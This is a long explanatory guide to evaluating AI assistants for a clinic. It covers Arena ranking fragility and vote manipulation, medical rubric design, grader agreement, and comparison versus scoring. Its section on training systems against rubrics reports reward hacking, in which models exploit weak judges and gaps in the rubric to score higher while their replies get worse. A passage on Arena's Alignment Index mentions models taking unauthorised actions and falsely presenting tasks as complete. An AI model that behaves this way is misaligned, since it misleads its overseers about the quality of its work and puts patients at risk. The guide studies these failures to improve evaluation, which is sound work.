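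The estimate can still be imprecise after the comparison reaches its target number of votes. If B wins 52.9% of 2,400 votes, it leads by about 20 Elo points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50.9% to 54.9%, or from 6 to 34 points. The clinic can reasonably conclude that patients prefer B, but not that they prefer it by 20 points.

### Intervals, ranks and a handful of votes

A rank alone doesn't show this uncertainty. In the version of Arena's ranking with 4,273 votes for the leader, the leader had 1,526 ± 10 points and the next model had 1,522 ± 5. These ranges overlap too much to tell which model voters preferred. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which it defines as the best and worst places a model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals. The first two models could each have been anywhere from first to third.

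Further down the ranking, the models' scores are closer together and the range of possible ranks is much wider. The models in 23rd and 24th place both had 1,485 points. The first had 43,925 votes and could have ranked anywhere from 13th to 34th. The second had only 3,995 votes and could have ranked anywhere from 9th to 50th, so its listed rank is almost meaningless.

Huang and colleagues tested the fragility of top ranks in a different way, by checking whether removing very few votes, chosen to do the most damage, would change the leading model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking model to confirm the change. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough, which amounts to two votes in a public set of 57,477.

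The 64 models in the public set have about 1,800 votes each, so removing one loss raises a model's score by perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 points. A lead that disappears when two votes are removed must have been smaller than about one point. The result shows that the top two models were effectively tied, even though the list displayed them as first and second. It doesn't show that the whole ranking is worthless.

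In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended the test to seven datasets. They looked for the smallest number of votes or match results they had to remove or reverse to change the leader.

| Data | Votes or matches | Removals needed | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
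| Chatbot Arena, model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| MT-Bench, human voters | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 3 |

The search needed to remove five votes from the Arena data. Such searches use approximations, so they prove that removing a certain number of votes is enough, but not that removing fewer would fail.

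Every basketball game has an undisputed winner, yet removing 24 games out of almost 110,000 changes the top team, so a fragile lead isn't proof of careless voters. Huang and colleagues found that fragility depends on the gap between scores, and that rankings from human voters and from model judges are about equally fragile. They suggest that MT-Bench is less fragile because it used expert voters and carefully written prompts, but a larger gap at the top could have the same effect.

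These studies also describe the worst case. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed or changed votes at random, the order of the models barely moved. They tried a stricter test too, requiring a lower-ranked model to overtake a higher-ranked one by more than the margin of error. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply overtaking it, although several rankings still failed the test. The clinic can run a simple version of the check by removing the few most influential votes and fitting the scores again. If the winner changes, the clinic should report a tie.

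People can also cast votes to manipulate the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred fake votes changed the top of Arena's ranking. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal. This filter also catches people who click at random, a problem the clinic would have if it paid patients for each vote.

### The dispute over Arena's rules

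The most serious criticism of Arena concerned its rules rather than its statistics. In 2025, critics said that it let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They also said that makers of proprietary models had much better access to the voters' data than makers of open models, and could use it to tune their models to the site. Their last complaint was that Arena had retired many models without telling the companies that made them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues, who call the problem the "leaderboard illusion", found that removing an influential model from the data could change the order of many others, which supports part of this last complaint.

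Publishing only the best result inflates a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company submits ten equally good versions of a model, and each gets 1,000 votes. The margin of error is then about ±20 points, so the ten scores will differ by chance. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 16 points too high, which is most of the gap between first and fifth place on Arena.

Arena defends the practice by arguing that AI companies test many versions before a release anyway, and that testing on a public site gives the public some influence over which version they release. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selective publication, because Arena gives the results for unreleased versions only to the company.

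Arena has changed several rules since then. In July 2025 it began giving more weight to pairings that occur less often, which helps models with few votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), this widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for any score that includes votes from before a model's release. The label stays until the released model has collected enough new votes, which should remove much of the luck from the score. Arena has also published the code behind its rankings (LMArena, *Arena-Rank*), so outsiders can now recalculate scores from the data it releases.

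Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy. A company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the version Arena tested is the one it will release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the result whatever it is. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

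These rules deal fairly well with unexplained removals and with luck in the published scores, but less well with unequal access. Companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw the ones that do badly, and Arena gives them the conversations from those tests to help them improve their models. A company that tests often therefore learns more about what Arena's voters like.

The clinic could face the same problem on a small scale if a supplier asks to try a few settings first. The clinic should decide in advance how many versions to try, report all the results, and compare the chosen version on messages the supplier hasn't seen.

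### What a preference score leaves out

Even an honest and precise score doesn't explain why a system won. Voters may like a reply because it is correct, or because it is long, confident and neatly formatted. Style control is an attempt to separate these reasons. The analyst measures some feature of each reply, such as its length or the number of headings, and adds the difference to the Bradley-Terry model:

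$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a system's strength, $x$ is the length of its reply, $\beta$ is the effect of length on votes, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference into a probability. The fit estimates $\beta$ from all the votes at once. If B wins 65% of votes overall but only 55% when the replies are equally long, style control would reduce its lead from 108 points to about 35.

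The adjusted score is useful but not necessarily fairer. In the chest-pain example, Reply B is longer because the assistant asks about fainting, shortness of breath and recent surgery. Those questions make it the better reply, and correcting for length would treat part of their value as style. The method also needs the difference in length to vary between pairs. If B's replies are always longer than A's by about the same amount, the votes can't show whether patients prefer B or just longer replies. The right correction can also differ between tasks. In August 2025 Arena went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default on its ranking of search systems, because style affected those votes differently and it wanted to study the effect first. The clinic should report both scores and read some of the pairs in which the longer reply won.

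Style control can't correct for mistakes that voters don't notice. If patients believe a confident but wrong reply about chest pain, as the lay participants in Shekar and colleagues' study often did, their votes won't reflect the error, and collecting more votes will only make the wrong result more precise. The clinic needs someone who can recognise such errors to check the facts separately.

Arena now measures some failures separately in its Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026. The index uses records of sessions in which models carry out tasks for users, and it covers unauthorised actions, false attribution, and cases where a model deceptively presents a task as complete. A voter comparing two polished answers could easily miss these failures. But because the index is based on agent sessions, the clinic couldn't use it to check whether a reply about chest pain was medically correct.

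Measures like these also need careful definitions. Arena's "steerability" score for agents originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes therefore got no credit, while one that made many had more chances to do well. The score had the wrong denominator, the same kind of error the clinic would make if it confused failures per message with failures per emergency. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to include every turn it could judge.

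Comparing Arena's ranking with one based on benchmarks gives some idea of how much preference and capability differ. The research institute Epoch AI combines benchmark results into one measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* ranks Google's model of that name first of 147 at its release in November 2025, and 55th of 240 in a later, undated count. On Arena, the model was still 24th of 427 on 22 November 2026. At least 31 of the 54 models above it on Epoch's index were therefore either below it on Arena or not listed there.

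The two rankings sometimes roughly agree. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was 80th on Epoch's index and 76th on Arena. The lists contain different models, and Arena often lists the same model at several settings, so small differences in rank mean little.

The gaps between models look smaller on Arena than on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best model scored 95%. Yet a model in 24th place on Arena, with about 1,485 points, would win roughly 44% of votes against the leader. Everyday prompts often don't require the abilities that such puzzles test, and two good replies to an easy question can be hard to tell apart. Arena's own data support this explanation. In November 2025 it created a separate ranking from the 5.5% of prompts it classed as expert-level, and reported that these prompts separated the models more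 sharply.

A clinic could use both rankings to decide which assistants to try. It would still have to compare them on its own patients' messages, because an assistant that wins on everyday chat or abstract puzzles may not be the one patients prefer when they are worried about a symptom.

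## Writing and scoring a diagnostic rubric

A win rate shows only which assistant the clinic's patients prefer, but the director also asked where each one fails. A rubric can show this if every criterion describes a failure the clinic would want to know about. To build one, the clinic collects real failures, turns them into yes-or-no criteria and weights each one. Two people then grade the same replies, and the clinic rewrites any criteria they disagree on before reporting a result for each criterion.

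### From failures to criteria

The clinic should start by reading replies. A doctor and a nurse could go through 100 replies to real messages and note everything they would have corrected. Writers who start from a description of a good answer will probably leave out many of the faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria produced by an automated pipeline. They found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to checking whether a claim was true or whether something unwanted was absent. Physicians wrote the criteria in OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, but the split was still 76.1% to 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what a reply should contain than all the ways it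 can mislead. Reading real failures helps writers identify those ways.

A language model can write the first draft of a rubric. For *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a model drafted each rubric from the patient's conversation and the doctor's actual reply. Physicians then pointed out missing criteria and wrong weights, and the model revised the draft until they had no more objections. The physicians also removed criteria that only the original doctor's reply could have met.

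Each criterion should test one thing. "Urges urgent care and explains why" tests two, and graders will differ over a reply that does only the first. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a model judge credited a criterion but three stronger models all marked it unmet. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the reply only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted something related but different. Writers can prevent many of these errors by splitting compound criteria, requiring explicit statements, and specifying exactly what the reply must include. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites research on educational assessment in which vague criteria also led human raters to interpret them differently or fall back on their overall impression.

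The right number of criteria depends on the task. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) piloted rubrics for full clinical cases and found that short lists missed essential content, while long ones spread the grading across minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the paper settled on 30. The clinic's messages are shorter, so a dozen criteria may be enough.

### Weights, penalties and the score

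Suppose a patient writes: "My chest has felt tight since I got up. How much aspirin should I take?" A small rubric for this message gives 5 points for urging urgent care, 3 for asking about the patient's medication and 2 for plain language, and takes away 6 for a wrong dose. The usual score is again the weights met divided by the total, except that only positive weights count in the total:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

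As before, $c_i$ is 1 when the reply meets criterion $i$. For a penalty, this means the reply committed the fault. A reply that meets every positive criterion and commits no faults scores 1.

| | Urges urgent care (+5) | Asks about medication (+3) | Plain language (+2) | Wrong dose (−6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | (5 + 3 + 2 − 6) / 10 = 0.4 |
| Reply 2 | no | yes | yes | no | (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 |
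| Reply 3 | yes | no | no | no | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |

Reply 2 never mentions urgent care, but it scores higher than Reply 1 and the same as Reply 3, which sends the patient to hospital. A patient who follows Reply 2 may instead stay at home answering questions about tablets.

Small changes in the scoring formula matter too. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the benchmark, a single reply can score below zero, and only the final average has a minimum of zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on rubrics, describes a version that raises each negative score to zero before averaging. If 10 replies in 100 score −0.6 and the rest score 0.8, the average is 0.66 under the first rule and 0.72 under the second, so the dangerous replies lower the average less under the second. Mahmoud and colleagues use a third formula, which gives points for every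 fault a reply avoids. With the aspirin rubric, a blank reply would score 6/16, or about 0.38, under this formula.

The clinic can choose its weights by first deciding how certain pairs of replies should rank. With a penalty of 6, Reply 1 still beats a harmless reply whose only merit is plain language (0.2). If the director thinks that no reply with a wrong dose should outrank a harmless one, the penalty has to be at least 10, because a reply with a wrong dose can earn 10 points elsewhere. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, applies similar reasoning. A reply gains 6 points for meeting one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting fault.

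### Piloting with two graders

Two people should then grade the same 50 or so replies independently, and the clinic should compute their agreement for each criterion. The graders can go through their disagreements together and rewrite the wording that caused them.

| First wording | What the graders disputed | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Urges urgent care | Whether "see a doctor soon" counts | Tells the patient to call an ambulance or go to the emergency department now |
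| Asks about medication | Whether "tell your doctor what you take" counts | Asks the patient at least one question about the medicines they take |
| Plain language | Whether one difficult word is enough to fail | Avoids or explains every medical term |
| Wrong dose | Whether a correct dose without a warning counts | States a dose outside the range in the clinic's leaflet |

The graders should test the new wording on replies they haven't seen, because they will remember their decisions about the old ones. The clinic should also add replies with deliberate examples of rare faults. If only one of the 50 replies contains a wrong dose, for instance, the pilot provides almost no evidence about whether graders can spot dosing errors. When graders disagree because they hold different clinical standards, rewording won't settle the dispute, and the clinic should apply the standard it has already chosen.

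### Reporting by criterion

Suppose each assistant answers 100 messages like the aspirin one, and all four criteria apply to every message. The figures are invented.

| Criterion | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Urges urgent care (+5) | 40% | 95% |
| Asks about medication (+3) | 90% | 40% |
| Plain language (+2) | 95% | 55% |
| Wrong dose (−6) | 2% | 9% |
| Average score | 0.65 | 0.65 |

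The average gives the clinic no reason to prefer either assistant, but A fails to send 60 patients in 100 to hospital, and B gives nine in 100 a wrong dose. B's supplier might solve most of the problem by stopping the assistant from naming doses, which wouldn't help A. The profile, the list of results for each criterion, matters more than the total because it shows what to fix and lets the director reject an assistant for a single intolerable failure, however well it does on the rest. The total is still useful for tracking many versions of one system, as long as somebody checks the profile whenever the total changes.

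Each line of the profile needs a denominator and a margin of error. If a patient has already listed their medicines, the second criterion doesn't apply, and the clinic should leave it out of both the points earned and the points available. Two wrong doses in 100 messages are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 7%, and nine are compatible with roughly 5% to 16%. The clinic would need more messages before it could say confidently that B is worse on doses.

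Profiles from published benchmarks show similar patterns. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, which met 60.2% of generic criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of criteria about the clinical content of the case. In Zhou and colleagues' consultations, some leading models met at least as many positive criteria as the doctors who had handled the cases, but also committed more penalized faults.

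A pass mark is another way to stop good results from hiding bad ones. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the average rubric score and the share of four-turn sessions in which every turn scores at least 0.60, or at least 0.75. A session fails if any turn scores below the mark, but within a turn, meeting an easy criterion can still make up for missing an important one.

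### How well graders agree

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 simulated conversations and 48,562 unique criteria, and that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Inspect Evals gives matching figures. Most criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. Physicians graded replies against these 34 to test how reliable the grading was. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each case was one reply and one criterion, usually with two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

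The successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026. It has 525 cases from clinicians' conversations with models, and at least three physicians reviewed each case (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). Its score includes an adjustment for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

These benchmarks usually report agreement as macro-F1. For two graders, the F1 of a label is the same as the agreement on that label that Vanbelle and colleagues computed, and macro-F1 is the average for "met" and "not met". The two raters of the 100 chest-pain replies agreed on 91% of passes and 20% of fails, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.56. That sounds better than their kappa of 0.11, but two graders who guess at random with the same pass rate will average 0.5, whatever that rate is. When the pass rates match, the conversion is simple:

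$$\kappa = 2 \times \text{macro-F1} - 1$$

Physicians grading HealthBench replies had a macro-F1 between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. That corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.14 to 0.46.

ClinConsensus, from Alibaba, did somewhat better. It contains 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, which 141 physicians built and reviewed. To check agreement, Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, grade the same replies from 11 models, which gave 82,500 pairs of yes-or-no decisions. The mean macro-F1 was 0.772. The groups marked similar shares of criteria as met (51.0% and 54.3%), so this score can be converted to a kappa of about 0.54.

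In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, for LEGIT, which they built from 24,406 Korean court judgments. A model reads the facts of a case and predicts what the court ordered. The rubric comes from the judgment and gives 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for raising the issues the court considered, and up to 3 for deciding them as the court did. The alpha is based on replies to 44 problems, which two groups of licensed lawyers graded.

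The lawyers may not have agreed much more than the physicians, because this alpha measures agreement on whole scores out of ten, while the ClinConsensus figure measures agreement on single decisions, where disagreements can't average out. Half of each score out of ten depends on the final order, which leaves little room for disagreement. On a problem with four issues, a dispute over one of them changes the score by at most 1.25 points.

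### Why some criteria are easier to agree on

LEGIT's criteria are unusually concrete. The court has already named and decided each issue, so a lawyer only has to check the reply against the ruling. A physician grading whether a reply "gives appropriate advice" must first decide what would be appropriate, and two physicians can disagree.

The reply has to be concrete too. In ClinConsensus, macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 on replies from Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 on those from DeepSeek V3.2. The cases and criteria were the same for all 11 models, so the wording of the criteria can't explain that gap. Zheng and colleagues found that physicians often disagreed about plausible replies that left an emergency threshold or a limit on medication implicit. One grader might accept "Don't ignore it if it gets worse" as saying when to seek emergency care, while another might not. However, different physicians graded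 different models, so some of the gap may come from the graders.

Borgohain and Mariathas offer evidence that wording has a limited effect on whether graders agree. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced more disagreement, but a model based on wording and length explained only 1.2% of the variation. Missing information mattered more. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. But the analysis covered only the 34 consensus criteria, which Inspect Evals describes as behaviours with strong physician agreement. The data probably excluded the vaguest criteria, so the study may understate how much wording matters.

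Borgohain and Mariathas recommend filling the gaps in the scenarios. The clinic can't do that, because its patients leave things out and complete messages wouldn't represent them. But it can write criteria for how the reply should handle a gap. Graders can agree on whether a reply asks about shortness of breath even if nobody knows whether the patient has it.

### Missing criteria, double counting and arbitrary weights

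If a rubric is missing a criterion, a reply can score well even though a clinician would reject it. The clinic can look for such gaps before it grades anything by deliberately damaging good replies and checking whether their scores fall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with 300 clinical cases. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a needless, risky test raised the score by 0.3 points because no criterion penalized it. Naming another relevant item, with no analysis, raised the score by 7.3 points. If the clinic removes the referral from a reply and the score barely changes, the rubric needs another criterion or a heavier weight.

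A criterion can also be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 about clinical matters, 881 had support in a guideline, 67 didn't appear in the guideline, and 28 contradicted it. A language model did most of the matching, with an estimated error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria. Some of the 28 contradictions may be matching errors, so a physician should read those criteria before anyone deletes them.

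Double counting happens when two criteria reward the same behaviour. Suppose the clinic adds "tells the patient where to get emergency help", worth 4 points, to the aspirin rubric. Almost any reply that urges urgent care will meet it. Reply 3 rises from 0.5 to 9/14, or 0.64, and Reply 2 falls to 5/14, or 0.36, although neither reply has changed. The two criteria will nearly always have the same answer in the grading data. The clinic can merge them, or recalculate the scores without one and see whether the assistants' ranking changes.

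*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) shows how to run such a check on a large scale. It used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Advice to see a doctor could earn points under a consensus criterion and again under criteria specific to that conversation. One version of the analysis left out all referral criteria and removed their points from both the numerator and denominator of the score.

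Weights are arbitrary when nobody can explain why one criterion is worth more than another. *GAPS* (2025), which derives its own rubrics from medical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for this. Arbitrary weights do most harm when a small change in them reverses a ranking. If a wrong dose subtracted 4 points instead of 6, Reply 1 would score 0.6 and overtake Reply 2. The clinic should try several defensible sets of weights and, if the winner changes, report that the total score can't show which assistant is better.

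Giving every criterion the same weight, as ClinConsensus does, avoids arguments over numbers, but it makes a reminder to drink water count as much as a referral to hospital. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is. LEGIT's weights are easier to defend because the paper gives reasons for them. Predicting the order gets the most points because it is the purpose of the task, and deciding an issue correctly gets more than noticing it because it takes more precision.

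### Systems trained to satisfy the list

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes replies, a judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the rubric covers only part of what makes a reply good, the model can learn to satisfy it while its replies get worse in other ways.

Long lists of criteria favour thorough replies over the kind that doctors write. When physicians answered 285 ClinConsensus cases, their replies met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria. On HealthBench, physicians without AI scored 0.13, while OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 (both figures are from Inspect Evals). Expert answers in *WHBench* averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500, so many criteria may reward material that a practising doctor would leave out. Haste may also explain some of the doctors' low scores.

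Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific rubrics. With a weak judge, the model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By the end of training in medicine, three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria the judge had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. A stronger judge kept the figure between 15% and 21%, but it couldn't fix flaws in the rubric itself. The three models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's replies as more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

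*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result. Training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in other text.

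The two papers give different causes. Mahmoud and colleagues point to faults that rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed referral by meeting easier criteria. To test this, the second study kept the wording of every criterion and changed only the scoring, so that related criteria earned points only if the reply met all of them. The consensus score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Shorter replies and different weights recovered almost none of it. These results are good evidence that adding up points does harm, but most of the loss is still unexplained, and missing criteria could well account for some of it.

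Both studies used small models, and model judges did the scoring. The damage also does not happen in every domain. In creative writing, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

The clinic can group its own criteria the same way. If a reply earns points only when it urges urgent care and doesn't state a wrong dose, Replies 1 and 2 score 0 and Reply 3 keeps its 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also adds a failure clause to each group. A reply that commits the stated fault, such as delaying urgent care, loses all the group's points. With both changes, the consensus score reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

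*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks gaming by counting the criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. To reduce gaming, it leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same list twice (*RubricArmor*, 2026). *RubricArmor* instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

A supplier that has seen the aspirin rubric can do this to the clinic without retraining a model, by adding an instruction to ask every patient about their medication. The clinic should therefore keep some of its criteria private, as well as some test messages. If an assistant improves on the criteria its supplier has seen but not on the private ones, a clinician should read its replies before the clinic trusts the score.

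## Comparing or scoring: which format gives steadier judgements

The clinic can now collect votes between its assistants or score each one against a rubric. With human judges, comparison loses most of its reliability advantage when both formats get the same number of judgements per item and equally good statistical analysis. With model judges, it can be less steady than scoring. Many evaluators choose comparison when either format would do because they believe it is more reliable. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, trace this idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. Tests of this claim often give comparison more judgements per item than scoring, or better statistical analysis.

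### Evidence from essay marking

Education researchers have tested both formats on exam essays. In comparative judgement, examiners pick the better essay in each pair, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. In ordinary marking, one examiner usually scores each essay against a detailed mark scheme. According to Walland and Benton, published reliabilities for comparative judgement tend to exceed 0.8 or even 0.9, while a correlation of 0.50 to 0.62 between essay markers might count as moderate.

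These figures don't measure the same thing. A correlation between markers describes single marks, whereas the usual figure for comparative judgement, scale separation reliability, describes scores that each combine many judgements. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between essays:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V - E}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the essays' scores and $E$ is the average squared error of a score. More comparisons reduce $E$. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per item were generally enough. Each comparison covers two items, so 150 essays would need 750 comparisons. They also recommend requiring a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

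A fairer test uses the same essays for both formats and counts the examiners' time. Benton and Gallacher did this in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), with 150 English essays from a national exam in England. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay. Two other groups had compared the essays, one in random pairs and the other in pairs that software chose by matching essays with similar scores so far. Nobody knows an essay's true score, so Benton and Gallacher checked how well each method's scores matched the same pupils' results in other English assessments.

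| Method | Judgements per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with language coursework | Correlation with literature results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparison, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| One marker, raw mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One marker, adjusted mark | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
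| Two markers, adjusted marks | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| All 17 markers, average mark | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Comparison beat a single raw mark, but part of the advantage came from the statistical analysis. Some examiners are stricter than others, but this doesn't affect comparisons because they involve no marks. Benton and Gallacher adjusted each examiner's marks for that examiner's average and spread. A single adjusted mark then did as well as adaptive comparison, and closed between a third and a half of the gap between a single raw mark and random comparison.

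The rest of the advantage seems to come from the number of judgements. Benton and Gallacher took every pair from the random exercise and looked up which essay a marker had given the higher mark. These rebuilt comparisons worked about as well as the real ones, so putting two essays side by side apparently didn't help examiners judge them.

Comparison took longer too. One comparison took 3.5 minutes and marking one essay took about seven, but each essay needed more than 13 comparisons. In total, comparison took about as long as marking each essay three times and predicted the pupils' other results about as well as marking it twice. The marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, and if an essay took 12 minutes to mark, marking it twice would take as long as random comparison. On the other hand, the examiners who made comparisons had marked this exam paper before and the 17 markers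 hadn't, which probably favoured comparison. The correlations are based on only 121 to 128 pupils, so small differences between them mean little.

The adaptive exercise also shows how a reliability figure can mislead. Its reported reliability was 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs. Random error weakens correlations in proportion to the square root of reliability, so if both figures were right, the adaptive scores should have had correlations about 16% higher, but theirs were lower. One likely reason is that an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck will then mostly meet other early winners, so few later comparisons can expose the mistake. Luck then spreads the scores out, and the formula counts that spread as real differences in quality. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* adds that the figure may be too high when judges apply different standards.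 The clinic should therefore pair replies at random, and if it pairs them adaptively, it should check the scores with a second group of judges.

### Evidence from model judges

When one model scores every reply, comparison has less to correct because there are no differences between strict and lenient examiners. Comparison may also draw the model's attention to the wrong things. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily style distracts a judge. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts and any errors unchanged. The judges compared each pair again. In a separate condition, they scored the answers one at a time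 from 1 to 7.

On average, the rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons and 9% of those based on scores. The four judges were open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The rates varied little with model size, ranging from 32% to 38% for comparisons and from 9% to 10% for scores.

A reversal isn't necessarily an error, because the judge's original preference may have been wrong. So Tripathi and colleagues also built a set of 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as an exact number of paragraphs. When two answers followed all the rules, the judges gave them the same score 85–93% of the time, but called them tied in only 2–7% of comparisons. When one answer broke one or two rules and sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while scoring stayed about as accurate.

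Some of the stability of scoring may come from its coarse scale. A judge with seven possible scores can't record a very small difference, whether or not it is real, and Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that scores can miss subtle distinctions. The judges they tested are also old by now. Comparisons can also contradict one another. In a separate test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% of cases.

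Huang and Zhou studied a different question, which format agrees better with people, in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (October 2026). They had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. The model rated each paper from 1 to 10 in one condition and compared pairs in another, with about ten comparisons per paper. Huang and Zhou converted the comparisons into Elo scores and rescaled these to span 1–10. The two formats ranked the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with the human reviewers' average scores was 0.42 for ratings and 0.41 for comparisons.

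Comparison looked far better when the scores were used to accept or reject papers. Huang and Zhou counted a score of at least 6 as an acceptance. Of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, the comparisons rejected 66.4% and the ratings only 4.3%. But the ratings failed because the model had put 97% of papers between 6 and 8, at or above the cutoff. The comparison scores covered the whole scale, partly because Huang and Zhou had stretched them.

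Suppose three papers deserve 3, 5 and 8, and the model rates them 6.2, 6.8 and 7.6. The order is right, but all three pass. Raising the pass mark to 7 corrects the decisions without changing any rating. Huang and Zhou tried this on all 11,513 scored submissions. They set each method's pass mark so that it rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the reviewers' scores did. The ratings' agreement (kappa) with the reviewers' decisions rose from 0.004 to 0.112, while comparisons reached 0.079. The ratings also used fewer model calls, 3 per paper against 12.5 for comparisons. With equal numbers of calls on the original 232 papers, the average of five ratings had a correlation of 0.48, against 0.41 for comparisons.

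Neither format was good enough to decide which papers to accept. On the full set, rejecting every paper would have been more accurate than any method tested. Fitting the comparisons with a sounder method, such as Bradley-Terry, might have improved their results somewhat. The best format also depended on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B it was a tournament of comparisons, although the correlation was only 0.14.

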